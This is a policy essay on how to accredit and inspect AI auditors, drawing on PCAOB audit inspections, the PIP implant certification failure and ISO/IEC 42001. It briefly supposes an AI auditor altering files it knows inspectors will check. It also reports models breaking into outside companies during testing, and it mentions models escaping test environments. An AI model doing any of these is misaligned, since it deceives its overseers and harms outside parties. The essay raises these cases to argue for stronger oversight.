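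Audit firms care enough about inspection results to cheat. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that it altered old audit files after obtaining a confidential list of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. An AI auditor that knew which reports a regulator would check could alter its files in the same way.

### Whether inspection improved audits

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) is the most useful study for judging accreditation. It compares registered auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with registered auditors that it couldn't. Both groups exist because foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, as American ones must, but some governments have barred its inspectors.

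The auditors open to inspection did better work than those who weren't on three measures. They warned more often that a client might not survive, they reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients did less to manipulate reported profits. The two groups had not differed before the inspection regime began, and the gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

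This is good evidence that inspection adds something beyond registration. It is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because governments that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that also affected audits. Auditors could also have issued more warnings because they had become more cautious, not more accurate, though caution alone would not so easily explain why their clients manipulated profits less.

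Inspection seems to change how auditors work in general. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examines foreign auditors' work for non-US-listed clients in 55 countries. Those audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, beyond the improvement that the threat of inspection had already produced.

Investors also came to trust audited accounts more. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around an earnings announcement, relative to the gap between its earnings and analysts' forecasts. If investors believe the figures, the same gap should move the price more. The PCAOB introduced inspections in stages, which allowed a comparison between companies whose auditors had already been inspected and those whose auditors had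 not. After inspections began, prices responded almost 20 per cent more strongly to the same gap.

Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect around the same time and could also have raised confidence. But the response was stronger among companies exempt from the Act's most expensive rule on financial controls. The PCAOB spread small auditors' first inspections over three years, and the response also appeared among those auditors' clients. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, which did not fund the study. Their result shows that investors trusted the accounts more, but it is weaker evidence that the accounts were more reliable.

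### Recent inspection results

The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
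|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, counted only one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025.

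Even so, the rates are high for a profession that has had public inspectors for more than 20 years. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 39 per cent of audits in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

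#### Doubts about the 2025 figures

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions the latest fall in the Big Four's rate, from 20 to 8 per cent. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. He puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but that doesn't show whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

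Kramer suspects that the inspectors' superiors are responsible for the fall in rates. Under the Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and reduced its staff. The board can remove findings that its staff propose, and the SEC can overturn findings after the board approves them. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, worked at EY for 40 years, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* (2026). EY's rate fell furthest among the Big Four, and EY attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer concedes that his explanation is speculative because the law keeps dealings between the firms, the board and the SEC secret.

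BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025* reports that fines on auditors also fell that year, by 66 per cent to $17.9 million, and that the PCAOB imposed nearly all of its own fines before its previous chair resigned in July.

Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to read individual audit files mainly to confirm that the system works. "Audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements," he said, as quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved amendments in November to a new standard for those systems, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. This focus on systems could help inspectors find the causes of bad audits. But a firm can have a well-designed system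 on paper and still do poor work, so how well the approach works depends heavily on how many files inspectors still read.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

European regulators learned from the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, that an approved system can prove little. To sell a higher-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess such products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. From 1997, PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

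PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports that an unusually high number of implants had ruptured. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

European law required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design documents for the implants and inspect the company periodically to confirm that it followed the approved system. The law allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and gave notice every time. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland, and a French court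 later sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

#### What the courts held

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German patient's lawsuit against TÜV Rheinland. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. If the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, however, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

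The German courts rejected her claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021 and held it liable to many of the women who had sued.

The 2017 ruling exposed a weakness in the scheme's design. A certifier had to investigate only when it saw warning signs, so it had little reason to look for them. An AI auditor whose contract covered only the documents a developer chose to supply would be in much the same position, and could miss a fault without breaking any rule.

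#### How Europe tightened the rules

In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years. It also tightened the supervision of notified bodies, and teams from the Commission and several member states began to assess them. A new regulation on medical devices, which took full effect in May 2021, made surprise audits compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples and apply for designation again.

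Only about 20 notified bodies had been approved under the new medical device regulation by the time it took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers struggled to get certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 for fear of shortages. It is hard to tell whether devices have become safer, because the regulation changed many other requirements at the same time. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, and TÜV Rheinland is a notified body again.

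A U.S. or California licensing scheme for AI auditors could run into the same shortage, and the regulator would then have to lower its standards or delay audits.

### What already exists for AI

Certification of AI companies began before any of the current bills. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it uses or develops. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns every year, and the organisation must renew the certificate after three years.

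A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and covers the certifiers themselves, including what their auditors must know. National accreditation bodies apply such standards by reviewing certifiers' files and watching some of their audits. The British and German governments recognise UKAS and DAkkS for this role, while in the United States a private nonprofit, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, does most of the work. Certifiers are therefore already inspected in some form, and they may not advise a client on the same management system they certify. But accreditation bodies can't fine certifiers and can only suspend, withdraw or narrow their accreditation.

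The larger limitation is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company is managed and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. The developer decides which risks it will accept and which parts of its business the certificate will cover. An auditor can confirm that the developer assessed the risk of a model escaping from a test environment, named someone responsible and recorded a decision, without testing whether the model can escape. The certificate is useful to a bank that buys a chatbot and wants evidence of orderly management, but of little use to a regulator that wants to know whether a frontier model can break into other companies' systems.

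Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited American certifier. The next year, its models broke into three outside companies during testing, and nobody noticed for months. The standard did not require Schellman to check whether Anthropic's models could do this, so the break-ins don't suggest that Schellman did its job badly.

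### Auditing firms' criticism of the White House Accord

Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, wants stricter rules for AI auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she supports the White House Accord's call for outside auditors but objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then issues a favourable report.

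Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and an independent review of each assessor's quality. She also argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies a person to assess everything, a point that applies to Schellman as much as to METR.

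In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan, vice-president of strategy and innovation at another auditing firm, A-LIGN, also calls for auditor rules under the Accord. He argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both firms would gain from the rules they propose. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page lists ISO 42001 among the firm's services. If the signatories of the Accord required accreditation, these firms would already have much of what they need, while a small nonprofit might need months to apply. The firms' criticism of the Accord is still correct, but a definition of "qualified" that relied heavily on management-system credentials would favour the auditors who are least able to test a frontier model.

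By contrast, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees merit in letting developers choose an auditor that has no government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of licensing and lets methods change quickly. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that broke its public promise. The shortage of notified bodies in Europe supports Cato's worry about licensing. Its point about enforcement is weaker, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to hire an "independent" auditor when nobody has defined the word.

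The PCAOB is unlikely to fill this gap, even though it created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division on 10 November (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Its legal authority covers financial audits of public companies and brokerage firms, not safety audits of AI models.

### What a licence needs behind it

Inspecting an auditor's own files has the strongest evidence in its favour, because Lamoreaux found a difference between auditors who were subject to inspection and auditors who were not, although all of them had to meet the same registration requirement. Inspection also suits AI better than repeating an auditor's tests on an unpredictable model. An inspector would not need to know how dangerous the model is to check whether the evidence in METR's or Accenture's files supported the published conclusion, or whether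 anyone had removed a finding between drafts.

Sanctions give auditors a reason to care what the inspector finds, and they need to vary in severity. The collapse of Andersen cut the number of very large accounting firms from five to four, and losing a firm would be even more damaging if a regulator had licensed only a few AI auditors. The regulator could realistically impose fines, suspend auditors or publish uncorrected faults, but the FRONTIER Act sets no fines for IVOs.

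The case for limiting an auditor's other business is less certain. Andersen earned more from Enron's other work than from the audit, and New York's garages were lenient with drivers whose repair work they wanted. But Congress imposed its ban on all auditors of public companies at about the same time, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Such a limit would at least cost AI evaluators such as METR little, since they do no consulting for developers.

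Little evidence suggests that accreditation alone keeps auditors honest. Andersen's accountants were licensed when they approved Enron's misstated accounts, and TÜV Rheinland was a government-designated body when it certified the maker of the defective PIP breast implants. California's SB 813 requires annual reports from independent verification organizations (IVOs), but these reports can't replace an inspector who reads the organizations' files.

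Inspectors can come under pressure too, and Kramer suspects this has happened at the PCAOB. He could raise the question only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor. He says no other American regulator with inspection powers has to do this. A law that licensed AI auditors could require their regulator to publish the same kind of reports, along with any finding that its leaders had overruled.
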